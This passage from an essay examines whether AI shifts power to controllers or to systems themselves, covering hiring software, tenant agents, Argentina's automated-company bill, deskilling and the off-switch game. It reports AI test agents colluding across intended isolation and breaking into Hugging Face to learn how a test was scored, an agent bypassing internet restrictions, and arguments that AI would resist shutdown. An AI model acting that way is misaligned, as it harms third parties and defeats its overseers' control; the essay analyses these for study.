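Each firm does better with the software, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each has a 43.8 per cent chance of hiring the candidate, compared with 45.4 per cent if both kept their recruiters. When the software underrates her, it does so for both firms, so the second firm seldom corrects the first firm's mistake. The supplier could therefore gain influence over both firms' hiring while the firms themselves do worse.

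A central question in one American lawsuit is whether employers or their software vendor's tools decide which job applicants to reject. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications, after more than 100 rejections. He alleged that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denied this and said its customers controlled their own hiring. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed much of the case to proceed because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated rejecting applicants to Workday's tools. She did not decide whether the allegation was true.

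### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic that people can stay in control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world, and argue that an organisation can have a very capable system and still decide how much power to give it.

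Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them and from adopting those products. A new model might learn to read X-rays better than most doctors within months. A hospital would then have to test it on its own patients, arrange insurance, retrain staff and decide who signs the report. Each step takes time and gives somebody a chance to set limits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them. They argue that supervisors have many options between approving every decision and trusting the system completely, including audits, automatic cut-offs and tight limits on what the system can access.

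They also oppose keeping advanced AI in the hands of a few trusted organisations, arguing that this would concentrate power and that one successful attack or bad decision could affect everybody. They would rather make society resilient, with many defenders who can use the same tools as attackers.

In November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan published a joint statement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly overtakes people. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until much stronger systems arrived, and that such systems would not be normal if developers built and deployed them within a few years. They also agreed that AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems. They therefore disagree largely about how soon stronger systems will arrive and how quickly people will adopt them.

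Even when institutions keep power with people, those people may be few. The hospital's managers might use their control over the X-ray system to cut half the radiologists, and radiologists would then have less say over how the hospital treats patients. Institutions can also be slow to stop a harmful system, as Robodebt showed.

### A capable delegate for everyone

Power could also spread because ordinary people can delegate to AI too. Large organisations have staff to write letters, read contracts and wait on the phone, while a tenant or patient usually has to do all this alone and often gives up.

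In American health insurance, for example, people with plans from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1 per cent of denied claims in 2023, according to KFF, a health research organisation. Insurers reversed 44 per cent of the denials that people appealed. At those rates, 1,000 denials would lead to fewer than 10 appeals, and about 4 would succeed. If AI agents made appealing easy enough that 200 people did it, and only 30 per cent succeeded because their cases were weaker on average, 60 people would get their money. This would require no new law, because patients already have the right to appeal and lack only the time and skill.

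Insurers could respond with systems that reject appeals just as quickly. The agent would then be more useful to a patient who could take her case to an independent reviewer.

When people can't rely on a right, they have to bargain. Suppose a tenant would pay up to £1,200 a month for a flat, the landlord would accept £900, and they split the difference at £1,050. If the tenant's agent finds an equally good flat for £1,000, she will no longer pay more than that for the first one, and splitting the difference gives £950. If the landlord's agent finds another tenant who would pay £1,100, the rent rises to £1,150. In both cases the agent is worth £100 a month to its side because it can search for alternatives, and an agent that could only write polite letters might be worth nothing.

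The tenant loses this advantage if all the landlords rely on the same pricing software. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, and accused it of using landlords' private data to help them avoid competing. RealPage denied wrongdoing, and in November 2025 it agreed to a settlement that would limit the data it could use.

Who gains also depends on the quality of each side's agent. In 2025, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models negotiate with one another as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Stronger models tended to get better deals, and some agents overspent their budgets or accepted unreasonable offers. If a landlord can afford a better agent than the tenant can, giving both an agent may help the landlord more.

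The tenant's agent must also work for the tenant. Kapoor, Lazar and the legal scholar Noam Kolt made this argument in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025). They expected agents controlled by the big internet companies to increase surveillance and make it harder for customers to leave. They wanted people to control their own agents, which would require public access to computing power and capable models, common technical standards, and rules to stop platforms from shutting competitors out. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon for customers. Amazon said the agent did not identify itself, and Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying.

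Lewis would say that a tenant who rents an AI agent is like the airline passenger, because she is using someone else's power. His objection has some force, since the provider can raise the price, change the model or close her account. It is weaker if she can switch to another provider in an afternoon or run a model on her own computer.

### The intelligent slave

Wiener took it for granted that slavery is cruel, and argued that it also contradicts itself, because no slave can be both fully intelligent and fully obedient. He drew on this argument when he compared intelligent machines to a clever Greek slave.

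He did not explain the conflict in detail. Suppose a Roman sends his slave to buy grain. The slave has to judge which merchants are honest and which news is worth reporting, and the Roman acts on what the slave tells him. A slave who never disobeyed an order could still determine much of what his master did. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the slave has real authority and the master has formal authority.

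But the Roman could still have sold the slave the next morning, so even a slave who dominated his master's actions held only power that the master could take back. Slaves also wanted things their owners had not given them, such as freedom, and a machine might not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. If he is right, a machine could be very intelligent and completely devoted to its owner's wishes, and Wiener was wrong about the general case.

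Bostrom argued that systems with very different goals would have reasons to seek the same means, such as money, computing power and continued operation. An AI system told only to cure a disease would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then no longer work on a cure. A system might therefore seek power even if its only goal was one that a person had given it.

A machine with no ambitions of its own can also harm its owner while doing exactly what he asked, so it serves him perfectly only if he can say exactly what he wants. Wiener retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man uses a magic talisman to wish for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed the young man and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener warned that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt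 must be sure its purpose is what they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

### AI as a fourth actor in society

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further than Wiener and propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They map how five forms of power move among these actors: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical. They want each actor to check the others, as the branches of a government do.

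They argue that states and companies are actors because of their position in society, not because they have human qualities, so an AI system could be an actor too. They do not claim that AI systems are conscious or deserve legal personhood. Like Harari, they contrast AI with earlier technologies, such as the printing press and electricity, that mainly amplified existing actors. They say AI systems now wield power in their own right, and cite systems that screen job applicants, approve loans and trade shares with little human involvement.

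Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues compare the law's view of AI to a drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. Regulators who see only a product check whether it is safe for a particular use. They may miss the system's influence across many uses, or intervene only after its designers have made the important choices. The hiring example supports this concern, because a regulator who inspected each employer separately would find fewer mistakes than before and could overlook the 2,000 people whom no employer would hire.

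But the regulator could address that by examining the supplier, which is already an enterprise. The examples of loans and job applications do not show that a system has power in its own right, because a bank can change its loan software or cancel the contract. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues are right that the results may not be fully attributable to any one person. They could still be attributable to a hundred people, as in Arendt's rule by nobody, and calling the system an actor might make those people harder to find.

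The proposal would be more convincing if AI systems did things that no controller had chosen and that controllers struggled to prevent. An incident in July 2026 showed some of this.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack and moved to contain them.

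METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They chose the attack as a means to a goal set by the test. They also worked together on a scale nobody had intended, which matters because plans for controlling AI often rely on keeping systems separate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations decide how much power to give a system. This case seems to weaken their argument, because the agents reached another company's computers before they had been released to customers.

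The incident is weaker evidence that the agents gained lasting power. They had access to another company's systems for a few days and apparently sought it for the sake of a test. OpenAI could contain them once it discovered what they had done, although that discovery came a week after the attack ended. To hold power in their own right, they would have had to keep computers, money or access while OpenAI tried to take them away. The incident doesn't show whether they could have done that.

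Nobody clearly benefited. Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in, and OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, OpenAI was harmed by its own machinery, so the incident is a poor example of a controller gaining power.

Later incidents suggest it was not a one-off. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other work with its most capable models. OpenAI could still stop its systems but had not prevented them from taking unapproved steps.

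### Companies run by AI

An AI system could keep power more easily if the law let it own property. In the interview with *El País*, Harari imagined giving an AI system millions of dollars and telling it to make more by buying and selling companies. According to Infobae, he called for laws denying AI legal personality for now.

His statement that Argentina had already authorised companies run by non-human entities was premature. In June 2026, President Javier Milei described a "non-human corporation" in the *Financial Times*. AI agents or robots would operate it, and human shareholders would be optional, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. But this was a proposal to Congress, and a Senate committee resumed its stalled debate on the bill only in August, Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado*. On 20 August, the senate of the province of Corrientes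 passed *Resolución Nº 14*, which describes the bill as still under consideration and asks the province's national senators to seek changes, mostly to protect the provinces' control of company registers.

The government's draft, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), is more modest than Milei's phrase suggests. It defines an "automated company" as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents, without needing employees for its ordinary operation. Its name must include the word "Automatizada". As with any other company, the company itself is the legal person, and its members must be humans or other legal persons. A company without human shareholders could therefore belong to another company, but not to an AI system.

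Under the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's draft, someone controls a company if they have enough votes to make its ordinary decisions or choose most of its administrators, or if they otherwise have a dominant influence over it. The definition covers only human beings and legal persons, so an AI system could run every part of the business and still not count as its controller.

Accounts differ on whether the bill let AI systems sit on company boards. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reported that an automated company would need a human administrator to oversee its operations, and that administrators who used AI to make decisions would still have to supervise the results. But researchers at the University of Buenos Aires read the original text as allowing boards of AI agents, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados operadas por inteligencia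 artificial*. In August, the governing party's leader in the Senate, Patricia Bullrich, said the party would seek to require that humans be responsible for such companies. iProfesional described the bill as still under debate and open to change after her announcement.

Diego Duprat, who co-wrote the bill, told CNA that automated companies already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers. A government representative said no companies or investment commitments were yet connected to the bill.

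The company's owners are the most likely to gain from such a law. Under the bill, the company pays for harm done by its AI systems out of its own assets, and its owners normally risk only what they agreed to invest. If an automated company with $50,000 in assets caused $2 million of damage, the victims could recover 2.5 per cent of their losses. Ordinary companies have the same protection, and a court could set it aside if the owners had used the company to break the law. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill also requires a human promoter with unlimited liability, which could give the victims someone else to pursue.

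A company with no owners would be a stronger case of a system gaining power. In 2014, the American law professor Shawn Bayern described how someone might create one. The founder sets up a limited liability company, writes an agreement requiring the company to follow a computer program's instructions, and resigns as its last member. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this, and a state could dissolve the company. But if the company survived, the program could own property and sign contracts through it, and no owner could overrule the program.

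### Applying the same questions

| | Who can change the goal? | Who can stop it? | Who benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared hiring software | The supplier, and each employer within the settings it offers | Each employer for its own vacancies, the supplier for everyone | The supplier, and employers if it finds better staff or cuts costs |
| A tenant's AI agent | The tenant, within the provider's limits | The tenant, the provider, or a website that shuts it out | The tenant if she has alternatives, and the provider through fees |
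| OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI, once it knew | Nobody clearly |
| An automated company under Argentina's draft | Its members | Its members, or a court | Its members |
| Bayern's company without members | Nobody inside it | A state or court | Whoever the program pays |

The hiring software and the automated company support the view that power goes to whoever controls the system. The tenant's agent could spread power, but only if she can change providers and websites allow the agent access. If one provider serves most tenants, it can set limits for all of them at once, so the provider gains power even if the agent's capabilities stay the same.

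The evidence that systems themselves gain power is weaker. OpenAI's agents chose methods that nobody had approved, but OpenAI could still change their goals and shut them down. Bayern's company would escape its founder's control only because the founder had arranged it that way. Stronger evidence would be a case in which the controllers knew what a system was doing, tried to change its goal or switch it off, and failed.

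## Why decisions keep being delegated and whether they can be taken back

A firm may be unable to take a decision back from an AI system because its competitors have delegated the same decision, or because the employees who used to make it have left. A controller could also lose power to an AI system by trying to switch it off and failing, but that would be less ordinary.

### From tools to agents

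In the early 2010s, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI would be much safer as a tool than as an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to the driver. An agent would also drive the route. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate working out the best action from carrying it out in almost any software, and leave out the second step.

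The pseudonymous writer Gwern disagreed, arguing in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that only give advice would lose out to systems that act. His economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

Suppose a clerk takes 50 minutes to draft a contract and a lawyer takes 10 minutes to check it. A firm that keeps the check takes 1.2 times as long as a rival that skips it. If an AI system drafts the contract in one minute, the check still takes 10 minutes, but the firm that keeps it now takes 11 times as long as its rival.

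The reviewer may also stop adding much to the decision. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, human players helped their side win by choosing among moves their programs suggested. By about 2007, wins increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argued that agents learn better than tools. A doctor who can order a blood test will usually learn more than one who has to work from an old file, and a system that chooses its own data and experiments has the same advantage. However, the language models of the early 2020s learned most of what they knew by predicting text written by people, and became very capable without acting on anything. Developers later trained them to carry out tasks as well. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If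 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to business sense and demand from users, which is closer to Gwern's economic argument than to his argument about learning.

Gwern accepted that laws, unusual cases and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

### Two firms and their reviewers

A simple game shows how this pressure works. Two firms each choose whether to have people review their AI systems' decisions or let the systems decide alone. The payoffs are invented. In each pair, the first number is Firm A's profit and the second is Firm B's.

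| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps review | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| Firm A delegates | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

If Firm B keeps its reviewers, Firm A earns 14 by delegating decisions to AI and 10 by keeping its own reviewers. If Firm B delegates, Firm A earns 7 by delegating and 4 by keeping its reviewers. Each firm therefore earns more by delegating, whatever the other does. Both delegate and earn 7, although both would have earned 10 if they had kept their reviewers. Neither can fix this alone, because if only one firm brings its reviewers back, its earnings fall from 7 to 4.

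A regulator could change this result by fining any firm that drops review. With a fine of 5, a firm that delegates earns 9 instead of 14 when the other firm keeps review, and 2 instead of 7 when it doesn't. A firm that keeps review earns 10 or 4 in the same two cases, so both firms keep it. The fine has to be more than 4 to make review the better choice in both cases.

Liability can have the same effect. If a system working alone has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm worth 500, and the firm has to pay for it, delegating costs the firm 5 on average. Unlike a flat fine, this cost falls as the system becomes safer, so a firm with a very reliable system could still delegate. But liability works only if the victims can prove what caused the harm and the firm has enough money to pay them.

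The firms' loss alone is not a reason for a rule. If they earn 7 instead of 10 because competition has forced them to cut prices, their customers gain what they lose. The case for a rule is much stronger if profits fall because the unreviewed systems make expensive mistakes, or if people outside both firms get hurt. If delegating worked better for everyone, both firms might earn 12 by doing it, and there would be no trap.

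Rules are harder to enforce between countries, because no regulator can fine two rival armies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated competition between AI developers or states among the most severe of 24 AI risks. In late 2025 they estimated that, if governments and companies added no new safeguards, it had on average a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical safeguards, the estimate fell to 10 per cent or less. These are opinions about a race to release unsafe systems, which is only part of the pressure to delegate, but they suggest the experts thought rules could help.

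### What people want to delegate

People also delegate because they want to. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Between April and July 2026, each participant considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. They rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

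| | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.4% | 21.1% | 2.40 |
| Personal finance | 18.7% | 17.0% | 2.07 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 31.8% | 10.0% | 1.51 |
| All nine areas | 16.0% | 15.0% | 2.06 |

Most answers fell between the extremes. People who trusted the AI system more wanted it to do more, and so did people who had already used AI for the same task. The link with past use might mean that delegation grows with habit, or only that people who like delegating a task started earlier. Concern about privacy made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for other factors.

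Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person stays involved or has the final say. One participant wanted an AI system to find times for an appointment but to ask before confirming one. However, only 8.8 per cent of the usable written answers explicitly asked to review, approve or override the system's actions. Many people may have taken their own control for granted, because the question was about how the AI should do the task, but the answers are still weak evidence that people would insist on keeping that control.

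The survey measured what people said about imagined systems, and 62 per cent of the sample had a positive view of AI. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied actual use in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. Between April and June 2025, they interviewed and observed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. The participants used chatbots to write emails, prepare for meetings, check medical advice and work out what to say to a partner. Most of this is advice, so the person still acts, although the chatbot may shape what they do.

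Chatbots' mistakes rarely put users off. Rhonda, a business owner in the study, asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It kept telling her the work was almost done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much elsewhere in her life. Other participants worried about becoming dependent but did not plan to change their habits. One of them, Travis, had caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum.

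The study covered only daily users, so it excluded people who had given up on chatbots, and several of the researchers worked for Google, which sells one. The finding still matters for taking decisions back, because a company has less to fear from delegating too much to its system if users don't leave after a serious failure.

### Gradual disempowerment

Each decision to delegate may be reasonable for the person or firm that makes it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that these decisions together could still leave humanity without influence over its own future, even if no AI system plotted against anyone and each did exactly what its user asked.

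Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them openly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to do the work. That need gives people influence even when nobody is trying to use it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people other work to do. AI could replace human thinking in almost every role, and people would then lose the influence that comes from being needed.

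The argument is clearest in the economy. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour. A barista can buy bread because somebody pays her to make coffee, and bakers bake what people like her will buy. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink, and businesses have less reason to produce what former workers want.

Competition would push firms in this direction, as in the two-firm game. Employers also pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for software. And if a job seems likely to disappear, students won't train for it and firms won't teach it, so fewer skilled people will be available to hire even before AI can do the work well. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, a few years of rising wages would not show that workers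 were safe.

People might still become richer. If their total income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share of it would fall from 100 to 2 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment could become absolute if AI-run businesses then bid up the price of land and energy until people struggled to afford food and heating.

Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which limits how harmful a lasting belief can be. A sect that tells all its members to starve themselves, for example, will soon die out. AI systems could write, select and pass on ideas without depending on healthy human believers. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can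 now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, though, and Sydney spread largely because people found it entertaining.

The state would change too. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would depend less on its citizens, as Forethought also argued, and so would have less reason to educate them. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws, people might eventually need an AI system to find out what the law was.

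Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can harm as well as correct one another. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to sway both governments and public opinion. Even a well-meant correction can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, it solves much of the economic problem. But those people then depend on the government for their income, while the government no longer depends on them for tax revenue.

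### Objections to the argument

The political influence of retired people is hard to explain on this account. Few of them work or serve in the army, but politicians in many democracies compete hard for their votes. People can therefore keep their influence after they stop being useful in these ways, at least when they have a legal right to vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries that still depend on younger people's work. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, since no country has ever managed without human labour.

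Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI to states that depend on oil revenue, but Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that the order of events matters and that strong institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from. Norway is only a partial test, though, because most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes.

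Another objection is that somebody will own the AI systems. If the systems do what their owners want, the economy will still serve human wishes, though perhaps those of very few humans. On this view, the danger is inequality between people, and ordinary remedies such as taxes or shared ownership might work. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI labour may become too fast and complex for anyone to oversee, so even the owners would lose real authority over it. The two sides disagree about whether owners could still direct businesses they no longer understood. Shareholders do this to some extent already, by judging a company on its profits and dismissing its managers, but they could not tell from profits what else the company was doing.

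Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process. They suggest measuring it, for instance by tracking AI's share of GDP, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Such figures would help show whether the process has begun, which can't be established from the argument alone.

### Temporary and permanent losses

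Someone who hands over a decision may still be able to take it back. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish delegation from permanent disempowerment. People who have delegated a great deal may still have the right to decide, other systems or workers to turn to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Their loss of influence becomes permanent only when they no longer have a realistic way to restore it.

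The difference is easy to miss from day to day. Two towns might let the same software run their water supply, while only one keeps its engineers, manuals and hand-operated valves. Residents of both towns get clean water every morning, and the difference appears only when something goes wrong.

Whether people could take a decision back therefore depends partly on whether anyone still knows how to make it.

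### What happens to people's skills

Some of the most direct evidence on skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI systems that mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examines how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

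Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that four Polish centres began using AI routinely in late 2021. The study compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors did these 1,443 procedures. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

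The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the researchers did not randomly choose which doctors would be exposed to AI, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling anyway. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result had surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI was partly to blame.

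A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth) of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
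|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Almost all of their apparent lasting gain disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctors had done the examinations. Among the experienced doctors, the results make a fall as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, though they don't rule out a smaller one. The trial was limited because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and because any improvement with practice over the years could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline.

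In the Polish study, the doctors were still using AI in some examinations when the researchers tested them without it, while in the Norwegian study they had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after people stop using AI. That would help an organisation with months to take a decision back, but it would help much less if the system failed suddenly and the doctors had to manage without it the same day.

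The problem may also be worse in other work than in colonoscopy, where the doctor still holds the instrument and looks at the screen. An accountant who lets a system prepare the accounts gets much less practice. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes a study in which auditors who had mainly worked with support software were worse at audit tasks than other auditors with similar experience. In another study, students wrote shorter and more generic comments on one another's work after losing an AI tool that had helped them do it. That need not mean they lost a skill, since they may never have developed it.

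Buijsman and colleagues add that people can lose confidence as well as knowledge. A doctor who suspects that the system is wrong may be less willing to overrule it if she has not made a diagnosis alone for years. They don't regard every lost skill as a problem. Few people mind, for example, that calculators have made them worse at mental arithmetic. Losing a skill matters more when the person losing it is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes.

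### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out how much a person's judgment has to be worth before a machine should defer to it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot wants whatever a particular person wants but is unsure what that is. It has an action in mind and can do one of three things:

- It can act at once, without asking.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
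- It can wait and let the person either allow the action or switch it off.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the robot's uncertainty by drawing the value of its action at random. The person knows the value drawn, but the robot knows only the odds.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If the robot acts alone, the expected value is

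0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

A person who never made mistakes would allow the good action and stop the bad one, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot therefore does better by waiting for the person to decide, so it has a reason to leave its off switch working even if no one forces it to.

Real people make mistakes. Let *q* be the probability that the person gets it wrong, either by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one. The value of waiting is then

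0.8 × (1 − *q*) × 10 − 0.2 × *q* × 20 = 8 − 12*q*.

Waiting is worth more than 4, the value of acting without the person, only if her error rate *q* is below one third. If she errs 10 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 6.8. If she gets out of practice and errs 40 per cent of the time, it is worth 3.2, and a robot designed only to serve her interests would act without her.

As the machine improves, the person has to become more reliable to be worth asking, while she probably gets less practice. If the machine's action is good with probability 0.95, acting without asking her is worth 8.5, and waiting for her answer is better only if she is wrong less than about 9.5 per cent of the time.

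People may still have reason to keep the off switch once their error rate passes one third, because the calculation assumes that the robot has the odds right. Suppose the robot estimates a probability of 0.8 that the action is good, but the true figure is 0.5. Acting alone is then worth −5. Waiting for the out-of-practice person who errs 40 per cent of the time is worth −1, so even her poor judgment prevents much of the damage. A designer who doubts the robot's estimates therefore has a reason to make it wait even when its own calculation favours acting.

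The game also assumes that the robot shares the person's goal. A robot with a different goal might disable the switch no matter how good the person's judgment was.

### Taking a decision back

In 2019 Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls proposed that people should keep the power to choose which decisions to delegate, and should be able to reverse that choice. On this view, a patient who lets software choose the dose of her medicine keeps her autonomy as long as she can take the decision back.

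The principle is attractive because it doesn't require people to make every decision themselves. But it is easy to satisfy formally. Both firms in the two-firm game are free to bring back human review, though doing so would cut their profits from 7 to 4. The principle also leaves open who counts as "people". A hospital may choose to delegate a decision and keep the power to reverse it, while its patients have no say in either.

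Suppose a town council employs 40 planners who together decide 200 building applications a week, five each. The council gives the work to an AI system and keeps four planners. Two years later it learns that the system has been refusing sound applications. If it switches the system off, the four remaining planners can decide only 20 applications a week, so the backlog will grow by 180 a week. If hiring and training replacements takes 26 weeks, the backlog will reach 4,680. The council has the legal right to switch the system off, but it might well leave a faulty system running to avoid that backlog.

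It also took the council two years to discover the problem. Sienicki and Sienicki list detection, human dependence and systems that run in many places at once among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. Even a perfect switch would not undo harm already done, such as the demolition of a house because of a wrong decision.

The council could have prepared by sending one application in ten, chosen at random, to the four planners to decide without the system. That is 20 a week, the most they can manage. The planners would have stayed in practice and been able to train new colleagues. If the council had also run the system on those applications and compared the answers, it would probably have found the unfair refusals much sooner. It would also have needed copies of its records in a form that other software, or people, could use.

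These precautions cost money, so competition can push firms to drop them too. Suppose a firm in the two-firm game delegates but keeps a few trained people in reserve at a cost of 1. It earns 13 or 6 instead of 14 or 7. If the firm has a 5 per cent chance of having to switch off its system, and being unprepared would then cost it 30, the reserve saves it 1.5 on average, which is more than the reserve costs. If being unprepared would instead cost the firm 10 and its customers 100, the reserve saves the firm only 0.5 on average, so the firm will probably let those people go.

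## Laws and designs that reserve decisions for people

A firm has little reason to keep people trained to take over from an AI system if others bear most of the losses when it fails. Lawmakers can require the firm to involve people anyway, and engineers can build systems that leave some decisions to them. These measures can preserve a person's authority over the outcome, but they can also leave her only signing off on what the system decided.

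### Article 22 and its exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank's refusal of a mortgage has such effects, but a shop's choice of which shoes to advertise normally doesn't.

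An organisation may still automate such a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include its own safeguards.

If a bank's software refuses mortgages and a clerk clicks "confirm" on each refusal without opening the file, the decisions still count as "solely" automated under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018. For human review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. This is hard to enforce from outside, because a form looks the same whether or not the clerk read the file.

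### The SCHUFA judgment

A German lender refused a loan to a woman after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the details secret, and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument (case C-634/21). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

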